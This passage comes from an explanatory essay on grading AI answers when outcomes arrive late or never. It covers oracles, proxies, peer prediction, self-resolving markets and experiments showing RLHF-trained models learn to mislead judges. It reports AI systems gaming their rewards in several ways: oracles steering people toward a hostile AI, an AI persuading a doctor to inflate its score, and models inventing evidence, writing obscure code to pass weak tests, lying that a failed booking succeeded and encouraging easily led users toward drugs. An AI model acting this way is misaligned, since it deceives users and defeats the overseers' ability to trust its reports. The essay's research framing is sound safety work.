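The funder could pay for both projects without letting anyone know which one the oracle chose. That removes the effect of the recommendation, but the oracle still gains by choosing whichever project will impress the funder. Another option is a counterfactual oracle. In the rare case of an erasure, the funder picks two teams at random, pays for both and compares them at the end of the year, without ever seeing the oracle's answer. The answer therefore can't influence the verdict, but it costs a year's funding for two random teams.

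Waiting a year also weakens the safeguard of rewarding the oracle only for the current episode. If the verdict comes a year after the answer, the episode lasts a year, and slow influence can become worthwhile, as it did for the system that converted Bob.

The contest rules also allowed each oracle only one question per episode, so an oracle graded after a year can answer one question a year. Running several oracles at once creates another risk. Suppose people think any message of up to 5 bits is safe, which allows 32 possible answers, but their question has 1,024. They could ask two oracles for half of the answer each. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that if nobody can check either half until both have arrived, the oracles could each supply half of a dangerous message.

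### Choosing a plan by its judged consequences

Dai's "Consequentialist" entry in the contest extends the funding case to any decision. People list possible actions, a low-bandwidth oracle picks one, and they carry it out. After some time, a group of judges decides how good the consequences were, and this sets the reward. Dai noted that this entry more or less covered all his other suggestions for low-bandwidth oracles.

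A reply to the entry described a case in which a hostile AI was about to appear and one action on the list would stop it. The oracle would steer people away from that action, because the hostile AI, once in control, could give the oracle the highest possible reward. Limiting the oracle to a short list doesn't help here, since the damage comes from the action it picks.

A more ordinary plan can also change who judges it. Suppose a town asks an oracle which of two school reforms to adopt, then grades the answer by surveying the families still living there five years later. Under the first reform, 60 families in 100 are satisfied and everyone stays, so approval is 60 percent. Under the second, only 50 are satisfied, but 30 of the unhappy families move away, so 50 of the remaining 70 approve, or 71 percent. The oracle scores higher by recommending the reform that satisfied fewer families. The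 town could prevent this by surveying the original 100 families wherever they live, but it would have to plan for that in advance.

Another contest entry needed a much shorter wait. Researchers with a plan for building a safe AI list possible criticisms, and the oracle picks one. The researchers spend a fixed period on that criticism and on another chosen at random, then judge which was more useful to think about. If the period is a week, the oracle has little time to influence the researchers, but they will miss flaws that take longer than that to notice.

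### Late judges reward luck

A judge who knows how a decision turned out has trouble assessing the decision itself. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, had 20 students rate 15 medical decisions from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician chose a bypass operation for a man with chest pain. The operation would raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 percent of patients died from it. The average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, although the physician had the same information both times. Across all the matched pairs of cases, success raised the rating by an average of 0.70 points.

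Seven of the last eight students said afterwards that outcomes shouldn't count, but they had shown the bias too. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the bypass case with 692 people, each of whom read only one version. Success raised ratings by 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations, and by 0.64 among people who said outcomes should not matter.

Baron and Hershey also asked people to rate choices between a guaranteed 200 dollars and an 80 percent chance of 300 dollars. On a scale from −30 to 30, the choice to gamble got an average rating of 7.5 if the gamble won and −6.5 if it lost. The choice to take the guaranteed money averaged 15.1 when the rejected gamble would have lost and 9.3 when it would have won.

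This bias may do less harm in AI training than it seems. Over many patients, luck tends to average out, and advice that leads to more successes receives more reward. Baron and Hershey accept that outcomes are fair evidence of a decision's quality when the judge doesn't know what the decision maker knew, especially if the decision maker has a motive to deceive. Both conditions apply to an AI that may know more than its judge and gains from the judge's approval.

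The size of the judge's reaction matters more. If 8 percent of bypass patients die, the average rating is 0.92 × 0.85 − 0.08 × 0.05, or about 0.78. If the death rate doubled and judges rated each outcome as before, the average would fall only to 0.71. An AI trained on these ratings would therefore lose very little in rating by recommending an operation that killed twice as many people. It might also gain by always advising against surgery if judges rarely found out whom surgery would have saved.

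Hindsight affects estimates of probability too. Baron and Hershey describe earlier experiments by Baruch Fischhoff in which people who knew an outcome overestimated how likely others would have thought it beforehand. A judge who has seen a patient die may therefore mark down an accurate warning of an 8 percent risk as too mild. A developer could reduce this bias by asking late judges to record what happened and using a scoring rule to calculate the grade.

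### Do people come to like what they chose?

People who follow advice may grow fonder of the result simply because they chose it. In the classic experiment, participants rate some objects, choose between two of them, and rate them again. They usually rate the chosen object higher the second time and the rejected one lower.

For decades, the experiment could not separate a preference changed by choosing from one that already existed. Suppose someone rates two holidays 6 out of 10 but slightly prefers the one in Greece. They choose Greece and later rate it 7. Their taste may not have changed, because the first rating was rough and the choice revealed a preference they already had. *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021) combined 43 studies that avoided this problem, with 2,191 participants. Choosing still shifted preferences by 0.40 standard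 deviations (confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49).

Not every experiment has found that choosing changes preferences. In *Does choice change preferences?* (Alós-Ferrer and Granic, 2021), participants chose between paid lotteries, one of them plainly better. A particular lottery was randomly made the better or the worse of the pair, which determined whether people chose or rejected it. When they later compared it with a new lottery, they picked it about equally often whether they had first chosen or rejected it. Those first choices involved no real trade-off, though, and the study did not test choices that do. Deciding on surgery or a career involves many trade-offs, so Enisman and colleagues' result seems more relevant. But many of these experiments measure changes over minutes, which is weak evidence about how a patient will feel after a year.

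If the effect does last, people who judge advice late will rate it slightly higher because they followed it, whether or not it was good. An AI would then get better ratings by getting people to commit to a choice, even when they would have been wiser to keep looking.

### Leaving the verdict to future experts

A developer might leave the verdict to better judges, such as the experts of 2050 or a more capable AI. Armstrong similarly described the funding scheme as relying on "the judgement of our future or counterfactual selves". Future experts will know some things that today's judges don't. A spinal surgeon in 2050 could have thirty years of records on patients who had disc surgery, which would help a great deal in judging whether the surgery causes problems later. But the surgeon still couldn't say whether a particular patient would have recovered without it.

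AIs may also influence what the later judge learns. Future doctors may study textbooks that AIs helped to write, and a company may train its next model on conversations with the current one. An AI that cares only about its current episode normally gains nothing by influencing its successor. But if the successor's verdict sets its reward, the episode includes the successor's training, so an AI that could get its own opinions into the training data would have a reason to do so.

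Even without such influence, the AI can gain by predicting the later judge's mistakes. A successor built by the same company, with similar data and methods, might share many of the current model's mistakes and give them good grades.

The contest discussion produced a partial safeguard against chains of predictions that carry a hostile AI's words back in time. If a counterfactual oracle predicts N days ahead and an erasure hides its answer, people can stop using oracles for the next N days, so that what they write in that time contains nothing from further in the future. The rule doesn't protect against a hostile AI that appears within the N days, and it works only if people in the future follow it.

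Few developers could wait until 2050 to train a model, so most would have to grade today's answers against a forecast of the later verdict, and the forecast would have its own errors.

### When does waiting bring a verdict closer to the truth?

Waiting helps most when an answer has consequences that the judge will see and recognise, and that the answer did little to bring about. If somebody can list those consequences in advance, a machine can usually record them and the developer doesn't need a human verdict. A judge who waits is most useful for consequences nobody thought to list, such as discovering that a television with 8K resolution buzzes.

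| Question | What a judge can learn by waiting | What stays a matter of opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Which television should I buy? | Whether it works and does what the buyer wanted | Whether an untried one would have been better |
| What should I write to my partner? | How the partner reacts | Whether other words would have gone down better |
| Which research project should we fund? | What both funded teams produced | How much each result is worth |
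| Why did the restaurant close? | Sometimes a new document or witness | How much each cause mattered |
| Is quick relief worth the risk of surgery? | How the relief and any complications feel | Whether the earlier or the later self should decide |

Waiting may do little to help a person judge advice about whether to emigrate. Ten years after leaving, they may speak a new language, have new friends and be glad they went. If they had stayed, they might have been just as glad they stayed. In that case, they would approve of whichever advice they had followed, because following it shaped the views they now judge it by.

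## Can a proxy or other people's answers stand in for the missing outcome?

A developer who can't wait ten years to learn from an emigrant whether an AI's advice was good might grade it after one year by whether the emigrant has a job. This is a proxy, an earlier measurement used in place of the outcome the developer cares about. The developer could also ask several advisers the same question and grade each answer by comparing it with the others. Neither method requires a judge to decide whether an answer was good, but an AI can still get a high grade on both without being right.

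### Predicting late outcomes from early ones

Economists often need to judge a policy long before its main effects appear. Smaller classes may help more pupils finish school, but an education official has only the first year's test scores to go on. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine such early results into a single forecast of the late one. Their surrogate index is

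μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x],

the average late outcome Y among people with early results s and background characteristics x.

Estimating the effect takes two sets of data. Suppose an experiment shows that smaller classes raise maths scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2. Older records, which don't include class size, show that each extra maths point is associated with a 0.5-percentage-point rise in the graduation rate, and each extra reading point with a 0.3-percentage-point rise. The estimated effect of smaller classes on the graduation rate is 4 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.3, or 2.6 percentage points.

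This method works only if the experiment is sound, scores predict graduation equally well in both sets of pupils, and the policy affects the late outcome only through the early results, an assumption called surrogacy. Athey and colleagues note that surrogacy could fail if smaller classes raise earnings by improving skills, such as self-control, that tests don't fully capture. Researchers can't detect this failure from the two sets of data, because neither records both class size and the late outcome.

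Athey and colleagues checked the method on a Californian job-training programme for which they already had nine years of results. They set aside the late results from one site, Riverside, and predicted them using records from three other sites. Predictions from six quarters of early data came close to the long-run effect. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) checked the method on experiments at the video service Netflix. Conclusions drawn from 14 days of data agreed with those from 63 days about 95 percent of the time, but the early data identified only 65 to 79 percent of the changes that the later data showed to be worth launching.

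An early result can move in the opposite direction from the final outcome. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes the "surrogate paradox", in which a change increases short-term engagement with a service but lowers the number of customers who stay.

The successes came from job training and product changes that nobody had designed to raise a surrogate index. Rewarding an AI tutor by the index would push it towards the easiest way to raise it. If the tutor drilled pupils on the types of question in the maths test and their scores rose by 10 points, the index would predict a graduation rate 5 percentage points higher. But the drilling might not produce any more graduates, because the link between scores and graduation came from pupils who had mostly earned their marks by learning maths. Even if a developer established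 surrogacy for every teaching method in use today, it could fail for a new method the AI found.

### Correcting for a proxy's known mistakes

A yes-or-no proxy with known error rates allows an exact correction. Suppose an AI estimates the probability that a patient has an infection. A definitive test is too expensive, so the proxy is a quick test that misses 10 percent of infections and wrongly reports an infection in 30 percent of healthy people.

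Scoring the AI directly against the quick test would reward it for reporting the wrong probability. If the true probability is 20 percent, the test comes out positive with probability 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3, or 42 percent, so the AI would score best by reporting 42 percent instead of 20 percent.

Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, repair this by changing the scores. Let S(a, 1) be the ordinary score for a report a when the patient is infected, and S(a, 0) the score when the patient is healthy. The developer needs a score φ₁ to use after a positive test and a score φ₀ to use after a negative one, chosen so that the test's mistakes cancel on average:

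0.9φ₁ + 0.1φ₀ = S(a, 1)

0.3φ₁ + 0.7φ₀ = S(a, 0)

The first line averages over the possible test results for an infected patient and the second does the same for a healthy one. Write e₁ for the rate of missed infections and e₀ for the rate of false alarms. Solving the two equations gives

φ₁ = [(1 − e₀)S(a, 1) − e₁S(a, 0)] ÷ (1 − e₁ − e₀)

φ₀ = [(1 − e₁)S(a, 0) − e₀S(a, 1)] ÷ (1 − e₁ − e₀).

We can check the solution for an infected patient by multiplying φ₁ by 1 − e₁ and φ₀ by e₁, then adding. The S(a, 0) terms cancel. The S(a, 1) terms add up to (1 − e₁)(1 − e₀) − e₁e₀, which equals 1 − e₁ − e₀, so dividing leaves S(a, 1). The same steps for a healthy patient leave S(a, 0). The AI's average score is therefore the same as if the developer had known the truth, so a proper scoring rule stays proper.

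With the squared-error score, the two reports compare as follows.

| Report | Corrected score, positive test | Corrected score, negative test | Average corrected score | Average uncorrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | −0.74 | 0.26 | −0.16 | −0.29 |
| 0.42 | −0.36 | −0.10 | −0.21 | −0.24 |

With the correction, the honest report again scores better on average, but the scores are noisier. For the report of 0.20, the gap between the two possible scores grows from 0.60 to 1.00. If both error rates were 45 percent, the gap would be ten times as large as without the correction, and the developer would need many more cases. When the error rates add up to 100 percent, the test carries no information and the formula divides by zero.

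### What if the answer changes the error rates?

The proof treats e₁ and e₀ as fixed, which is reasonable for a chemical test because the AI's answer can't affect the result. Suppose the developer replaces the test with a doctor who makes the same mistakes when working alone but reads the AI's answer first. If the AI can persuade the doctor to say "infected" 95 percent of the time, whether or not the patient is infected, it can report a probability of 1 and average 0.08. If it persuades the doctor to say "healthy" just as often and reports 0, it averages 0.42.

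Both scores are higher than the −0.16 for honest reporting, and higher than 0, the average for a forecaster who always knows the truth. The corrected rule penalizes a report of 0 by 1.17 when the doctor says "infected", which should happen to 30 percent of healthy patients. To make up for this, it gives the report a bonus of 0.5 when the doctor says "healthy". An AI that persuades the doctor not to say "infected" gets the bonus and rarely the penalty.

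Without the correction, either kind of persuasion would average −0.05. The correction therefore increases the reward for persuasion, and the bonuses grow as the doctor's unaided judgment gets worse. The developer could measure the error rates again while the doctor can see the AI's answers, but that requires knowing the truth for a sample of patients, and the AI might persuade the doctor more successfully about patients outside that sample.

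Ratings and citations, like the doctor's opinion, come from people after they have read something, so persuasive writing can influence them. The same is true of karma, which one of Dai's contest entries used as a score. A persuasive paper can gather citations for years before anyone finds its mistake. Blood pressure and payroll records are harder to change through persuasion, but an AI may still be able to raise its score on them without improving the outcome they stand for. A health assistant graded on blood pressure could tell patients to sit quietly for ten minutes before measuring it. A careers adviser graded on six quarters of employment could steer people into any job that hires quickly.

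### Grading answers against one another

If no measurement can stand in for the missing outcome, a developer can ask several people or models the same question and use one answer to grade another. The simplest rule, called output agreement, rewards participants for giving the same answer as someone else. Goel (2023), in *On the Truthfulness of 'Surprisingly Likely' Responses of Large Language Models*, notes that this rule is weak because participants do best by all reporting the same thing, whatever they have seen.

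In 2005 Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed peer prediction, which treats a participant's answer as evidence about what a peer will say. The designer turns the answer into a probability forecast of the peer's answer, then uses a proper scoring rule to score that forecast against the answer the peer gives.

Suppose two accountants separately examine a closed restaurant's books to see whether the losses began before the rent rose. "Yes" and "no" are equally likely beforehand, and each accountant is right 80 percent of the time, with mistakes independent of the other's. An accountant who finds "yes" should expect the other to say "yes" with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.68. The designer therefore treats a "yes" as a 0.68 forecast that the other accountant will say "yes", and a "no" as a 0.32 forecast.

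| What the accountants do | Average score for the first accountant |
|---|---|
| Both report what they found | −0.22 |
| The first reports the opposite, the second is honest | −0.35 |
| The first is honest, the second always says "yes" | −0.28 |
| Both always say "yes" | −0.10 |

If the second accountant is honest, the first does best by being honest too. This makes honesty an equilibrium, meaning that neither accountant gains by changing strategy alone. But both always saying "yes" is also an equilibrium, and it pays more without either accountant opening the books. This equilibrium is uninformative because the answers no longer depend on what the accountants know. Liu and Chen report that participants in peer prediction experiments ended up in untruthful equilibria more often than in the truthful one.

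The designer also has to know the numbers 50 and 80 in advance to calculate the forecasts. Later versions estimate such figures from many similar questions, so they work better for labelling thousands of photographs than for explaining why one restaurant closed.

### Rewarding answers that are surprisingly common

In 2004 the economist Dražen Prelec published the Bayesian truth serum, which doesn't require the designer to know those numbers. Each participant gives an answer and predicts how often others will give each possible answer. As Goel explains, the score has two parts. The prediction score rewards an accurate prediction. The information score for an answer is

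log(actual share of that answer ÷ predicted share),

where the predicted share is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. An answer scores well if it is more common than people predicted.

Suppose 100 people are asked which city houses the Dutch government. The correct answer is The Hague, but many people will say Amsterdam. If 40 say The Hague and the predicted share was 20 percent, each gets an information score of 0.69. The other 60 say Amsterdam, and if the predicted share was 80 percent, each gets −0.29. The minority answer scores higher because people who know about The Hague also know that many others will get it wrong, while people who say Amsterdam rarely expect much disagreement.

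The argument for honesty assumes that people start from the same background beliefs and treat their own opinion as some evidence of what others think. A person who holds an opinion then expects it to be more common than the rest of the group predicts, and so expects to gain by reporting it. The argument also requires a large group whose members all behave this way.

If everyone agrees to give the same answer and to predict that everyone will give it, the actual and predicted shares are equal and both parts of the score are zero, so mindless agreement earns no bonus. A group could still swap "yes" and "no" in both its answers and its predictions. Every score would stay the same, but the designer would interpret each answer as its opposite.

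The rule can also reward sincere answers that are false. If 15 percent of a group sincerely believe in a conspiracy and the predicted share is 5 percent, believers get an information score of 1.10, more than the people who knew about The Hague. The rule was designed partly for opinions and tastes, where a sincere answer is enough. An AI trained on this reward for factual questions could be rewarded for repeating errors that are more widespread than people realise.

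### Forecasting the other group

Ezra Karger, Joshua Monrad, Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock proposed reciprocal scoring in 2021 for questions that have no answer to check. Forecasters predict the median forecast of a separate group of skilled forecasters and score better the closer they come. The hope is that both groups will aim at the truth because it is the most sensible target.

A forecaster with good private evidence may still have a reason to understate it. Suppose one of the accountants finds "yes" and so believes it with probability 0.8. If they have to predict the belief of another accountant of the same quality, who can't see this finding, their best forecast is the average belief that accountant would hold, about 0.61. That forecast understates the first accountant's own confidence. If they are instead predicting the view of a group that has pooled three independent opinions,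 the best forecast rises to 0.70, and with ten it is 0.78. A better informed group's view should be closer to the truth, so a forecaster gains less by understating their own.

As with peer prediction, both groups could settle on an answer that requires no thought. If each expects the other to say 50 percent, neither has a reason to say anything else. Keeping the groups apart prevents a forecaster from persuading the people who set the score, but an article that both groups have read can still mislead them in the same direction.

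### A market that settles itself

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, built a market on the observation that a well-informed peer can stand in for the truth. It works like this:

1. Participants arrive one at a time. Each sees all the earlier forecasts and then states a probability for the claim.
2. After each forecast, a random draw closes the market with a small probability.
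3. The last forecast, r, replaces the outcome.
4. The last k participants receive a flat fee. Everyone before them is paid for moving the forecast closer to r.

A participant who changes the forecast from q′ to q receives

r log(q ÷ q′) + (1 − r) log[(1 − q) ÷ (1 − q′)].

This reward is the difference between two negative cross-entropies, which measure how well a forecast fits r. It equals the expected gain under the logarithmic scoring rule if the claim were true with probability r. For example, if the last forecast, r, is 0.8, someone who moves the market from 0.5 to 0.7 earns 0.167. Moving it straight to 0.8 would have earned 0.193.

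Paying people according to how well their forecast matches the next one would invite manipulation. Srinivasan and colleagues give the example of a participant who believes a claim with probability 0.49 and whose successor has almost no evidence. If the first participant reports honestly, the successor also says about 0.49, and the first participant's cross-entropy score is −0.693. If the first participant reports 0.99, the successor assumes there is good evidence behind it and repeats it. The score rises to −0.055, and both participants have reported near certainty in a claim that the first doesn't believe.

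The market limits this by placing at least k people between a scored participant and the last forecast. Each brings their own evidence, which together reduces the effect of a lie. Srinivasan and colleagues prove an upper bound on the gap between a participant's own belief and what that participant expects the last forecast to be. The bound shrinks by a constant factor with each additional independent piece of evidence. Bringing it below one percentage point takes 21 later participants if everyone is as reliable as the accountants, and 461 if everyone is right only 55 percent of the time.

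Honesty is then an approximate equilibrium. If everyone else is honest and expects honesty from others, a participant who lies can raise their expected payment by at most a small amount, ε. A larger k makes ε smaller. A designer who knows how finely participants' evidence can differ can choose k large enough that every lie lowers the liar's expected payment. The proof assumes that participants have the same background beliefs, reason perfectly and make independent mistakes.

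The guarantee concerns what participants report, given what they know. If none of them has noticed that the restaurant's owner entered a loan as income, the market may settle at 0.8 for the explanation that the rent was to blame, and an AI that reported 0.8 will be paid in full. An AI that did notice could even lose money by saying so, if later participants couldn't follow its evidence.

Participants could also all repeat the opening forecast. Almost everyone would then earn zero, less than they would expect from honesty, because nobody would have improved on the previous forecast. The fixed ending also matters. Srinivasan and colleagues considered paying each participant according to the forecast a set number of places later, which would let people collect their money sooner. But if that number is even, participants can take turns reporting 0 and 1. Each then contradicts the person before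 and agrees perfectly with the person whose forecast sets their pay, which in theory makes their payments infinite.

### Six traders and an urn

If traders' payoffs depend only on the market's final price, they might ignore the question and just try to predict each other. John Maynard Keynes compared the stock market to a beauty contest in which judges try to guess whom the other judges will choose. Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams (2018), in *Self-resolving information markets*, suspected that traders would take the question at face value, because its content is the only thing they can all expect each other to notice.

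The test had six participants and ten rounds. In each round, three participants were randomly assigned to an ordinary market and three to a self-resolving one. All six saw the same five balls drawn from an urn, one per minute, and estimated the share of black balls in it. The ordinary market paid according to the urn's true contents. The self-resolving market paid according to its own price when it closed, at a time the traders couldn't predict.

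The markets' closing prices differed by about 14 percentage points on average over the ten rounds. Their average similarity score was 0.966, where 1 means identical, but the score makes the prices look closer than they were because it squares the difference between them. In one round, the markets closed at 72 and 24 percent and still scored 0.770.

The self-resolving markets were more accurate, with an average squared error of 0.012 against 0.033 for the ordinary markets. But nearly all of the difference came from the round with the 48-point gap. In that round, the urn held 28 percent black balls, and the ordinary market was far off. In the other nine rounds, the average errors were about 0.013 and 0.014.

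Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams acknowledged that ten pairs of markets were too few to support statistical conclusions. Only four of the six participants could clearly explain afterwards how the two payments differed. One of these four said there had been nothing to go on except the samples. The instructions may also have encouraged participants to rely on the samples, since they described the closing price as the market's judgment of the probability. A follow-up, *Self-resolving information markets* (Ahlstrom-Vij, 2020), found significantly higher correlation between matched pairs of markets than in a random comparison.

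The experiments show that people can treat a self-resolving market as though it had an outcome. This is easy when the question is about an urn, because everyone gets evidence and nobody cares what colour the balls are. If the question were whether a government caused a recession, traders might instead expect each other to answer along party lines.

The 2018 experiment also didn't include anyone who wanted to push the price. In *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets* (2024), Peter McCluskey objects that a manipulator in a simple self-resolving market may be able to set the price at will. In an ordinary market, other traders can bet against the manipulator and profit once the outcome is known, but if the market pays according to its own price, they may lose money even when they are right.

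McCluskey considered the design by Srinivasan and colleagues an important improvement. Since the market closes at random, M manipulators among N traders have roughly an M in N chance of supplying the last forecast. Five manipulators among a hundred traders would decide about one market in twenty. Srinivasan and colleagues also suggest averaging several closing forecasts, or having k trusted people forecast last. These measures help against a few manipulators, but an AI that can open ninety of a hundred accounts will usually supply the last forecast.

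McCluskey also doubted that traders would stay honest if they were certain the truth would never come out, and thought the market would be useful mainly where later traders were likely to know more. An example was the question in 2020 of whether to treat claims that COVID came from a laboratory as misinformation. The question was still open in 2024, but people had better evidence by then, so paying the 2020 traders for anticipating later opinion would have rewarded some real foresight.

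### Language models as each other's peers

Language models make peer prediction much cheaper to run, because a model can read a written answer and calculate how probable it makes another one. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, used a small model, called the expert, to score larger ones. For each pair of answers, the score is

log Pr(second answer | first answer) − log Pr(second answer).

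The first answer scores higher if reading it helps the expert predict the second answer. Qiu and colleagues reasoned that someone who understands a problem can help others anticipate both the right answer and the likely mistakes, while a misleading answer helps less.

They trained a model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores, without using any correct answers. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, although the expert had only 135 million parameters and would have struggled to answer the questions itself. Using ratings from an LLM judge with 7 billion parameters instead recovered less of the accuracy.

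The small expert's weakness may even help. An expert that can't solve a problem relies more on another model's answer than one that can, so a deceptive answer does more damage to its prediction and gets a lower score. When Qiu and colleagues had judges try to detect deception by models 5 to 20 times their size, the judges did worse than random guessing, but peer prediction still worked with participants more than 100 times larger than the expert.

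Performance varied widely by subject. Qiu and colleagues measured the correlation between average scores and actual accuracy, with 1 meaning that the two rose and fell together perfectly.

| Subject | Correlation between score and accuracy |
|---|---|
| Biology | 0.82 |
| Mathematics | 0.80 |
| Physics | 0.75 |
| Humanities | 0.02 |
| General knowledge | −0.56 |

On general knowledge questions, higher scores went with lower accuracy. The method did best in subjects where programs and experiments can already check many answers, and had almost no value in the humanities, where questions are more like the ones that never resolve. Every test question had a known answer, because the researchers needed one to measure accuracy.

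The method can also fail if too many participants deceive. In a test with four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, honest answers scored higher when one participant was deceptive, but deceptive answers scored higher when two or three were. With a smaller expert, honest answers usually still scored higher. The proofs cover only a participant who deceives alone.

*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) has models explicitly predict each other's answers, using the Bayesian truth serum as a training reward for groups of responses. A response's own answer is part of the group and could bias its prediction, but the paper shows that two such effects cancel when the prediction score has full weight. The best prediction is then the true distribution of the other responses. The score therefore rewards a model for predicting its peers' answers, whether or not those answers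 are right.

### Peers who learned from the same sources

Agreement among peers, like agreement among a panel of judges, is good evidence only if their mistakes are independent. Two accountants who learned bookkeeping from the same faulty manual may agree because it taught them the same mistakes.

Language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared pairs of models on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. In one set of results, the two models chose the same wrong option 42 percent of the time, compared with about 13 percent expected by chance. In another set, they did so 60 percent of the time. More accurate models had more similar errors, so replacing weak peers with strong ones may make the peers' answers less independent.

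Using models from different companies doesn't necessarily help. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found questions on which OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude models consistently gave the same wrong answer. Four models all failed 6 of 46 difficult science questions. The sample was small, and at least one comparison was not statistically significant.

Shared training data is only one possible cause of shared errors. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) adjusts for how tempting each wrong option is, since a tempting one will mislead models that have little else in common. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for sets of questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together, beyond what overall skill would explain. Most of the pattern came from a preference for certain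 answer letters and depended heavily on one small model, and the rest was marginal.

Ali's result suggests that not every shared error comes from missing knowledge. But a peer-grading rule rewards a shared error whether it comes from a common misconception or a shared bias toward option C. Written explanations have no answer letters, so it is unclear how far either result applies to them. Still, popular explanations of an event probably appear in many models' training data, which would make the problem worse for the questions that can't be checked.

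People who consult the same models lose their independence too. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, studied paid workers who might copy a language model's answers instead of thinking. Ordinary peer prediction would reward the copiers for agreeing with each other. They propose collecting some answers from a language model first, then rewarding workers only for agreement that those answers don't explain.

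In tests on two sets of subjective judgments and five kinds of language model, the adjustment worked against workers who copied some answers or guessed at random. People's answers had more in common with each other than the model's answers could explain. But separate answers from language models usually remained correlated after the adjustment, so the stronger conditions needed to rule out every way of cheating did not hold. The method also assumes that the developer wants human effort. If the AI knows something that people don't, the adjustment may remove that knowledge along with the copying.

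Liu and Chen's method for estimating error rates without knowing any correct answers shows how badly shared mistakes can mislead. It counts how often one, two and three people say "yes" to the same question, then finds the error rates that would produce those frequencies if their mistakes were independent. The designer only has to know whether "yes" or "no" is more often correct.

Suppose 20 percent of patients have an infection, and three doctors each miss 10 percent of infections and raise false alarms for 30 percent of healthy people. Each doctor says "infected" for 42 percent of patients, any two both say it for 23 percent, and all three say it for 17 percent. The method recovers the correct error rates from these figures. If the doctors instead copy the same AI, which makes mistakes at the same rates, all three figures are 42 percent. The method then gives an infection rate of 42 percent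 and an error rate of zero for every doctor.

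## What have experiments found when models are trained on verdicts?

Questions with known answers are the easiest way to test whether a model trained on verdicts learns to exploit its judge. Researchers hide the answers from the judge, train a model on the judge's verdicts, and count how often the judge approves something false. When nobody knows the right answer, as with who was to blame for a quarrel, researchers can measure what people approve of but have to infer whether the approval is deserved.

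### Judges with three or ten minutes to decide

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) hired 45 judges for two tasks in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In the reading task, a model answered a question about a long passage by choosing one of two options and arguing for it. The judge had three minutes to decide which option was right. In the programming task, a model wrote a program, and a student with experience in the programming language had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. The students could run the program on their own tests. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test in a larger set, which averaged 34 tests.

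Training takes far more verdicts than 45 people can give, so Wen and colleagues used imitations of human judgment. For reading, they used two reward models, one trained on people's ratings of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two models' answers. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests, because judges in a pilot had mostly relied on two or three simple tests. The hired judges then assessed answers from before and after training without knowing which were which.

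| What the training rewarded | Rise in approval | Wrong answers approved before | Wrong answers approved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading: ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading: Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming: the two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of correct answers barely changed in any of the three cases. After the model was trained on ratings of similar arguments, the judges' overall error rate rose from 42.9 to 58.5 percent, which is worse than chance on a question with two options. Depending on the reward, between 71 and 90 percent of the judges made more mistakes after the training, so a few gullible judges don't explain the results. The judges who assessed programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests for it, which suggests they hadn't stopped trying.

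The reading model made up evidence both before and after training, but the made-up evidence was more convincing afterwards. The model was also less likely to switch from defending one option to defending the other within an answer. The programming model's wrong programs became more tangled. Judges who couldn't follow the code relied on their own tests, and wrong programs could pass all of those. In one case, the judge accepted the trained model's program, which passed 27 percent of the full set of tests, and rejected the untrained model's program, which passed 58 percent.

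When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the answers became more accurate, and the wrong ones misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, since the training method was otherwise the same. But the models were small and the deadlines short, and the researchers didn't test more capable judges. In the reading task, the official answers came from three to five people who read the passage without a time limit, so that half of the experiment measures how far hurried verdicts fall short of unhurried ones.

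### Training on users' approval

Wen and colleagues' models had no information about the people who would judge them. But a chatbot trained on its users' ratings receives each user's messages before answering, so it can adapt the answer to the person who will rate it.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments that trained chatbots on ratings from language models playing the users. In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a trip, and the booking system returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give poor ratings when told about the error. Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had gone through, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea. In political conversations, it learned to agree strongly with whatever view the user seemed to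 hold, however extreme.

In another setting, users told the chatbot about a temptation, such as taking drugs. When all of them approved of being encouraged to give in, the chatbot learned to encourage them. Williams and colleagues then reduced the share of users who rewarded encouragement to 2 percent. The chatbot learned to identify those users, whose profiles suggested they were easily led, and encourage only them, while giving nearly everyone else appropriate advice. The result held even when the profiles didn't describe anyone as gullible.

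Standard tests can miss harm that affects few users. The chatbot that targeted 2 percent of users did no worse than the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language. Adding ordinary safety data did little to reduce the harm, even when it made up three-quarters of the training data. It did improve the test scores, so a developer who looked only at those might have thought the problem was solved.

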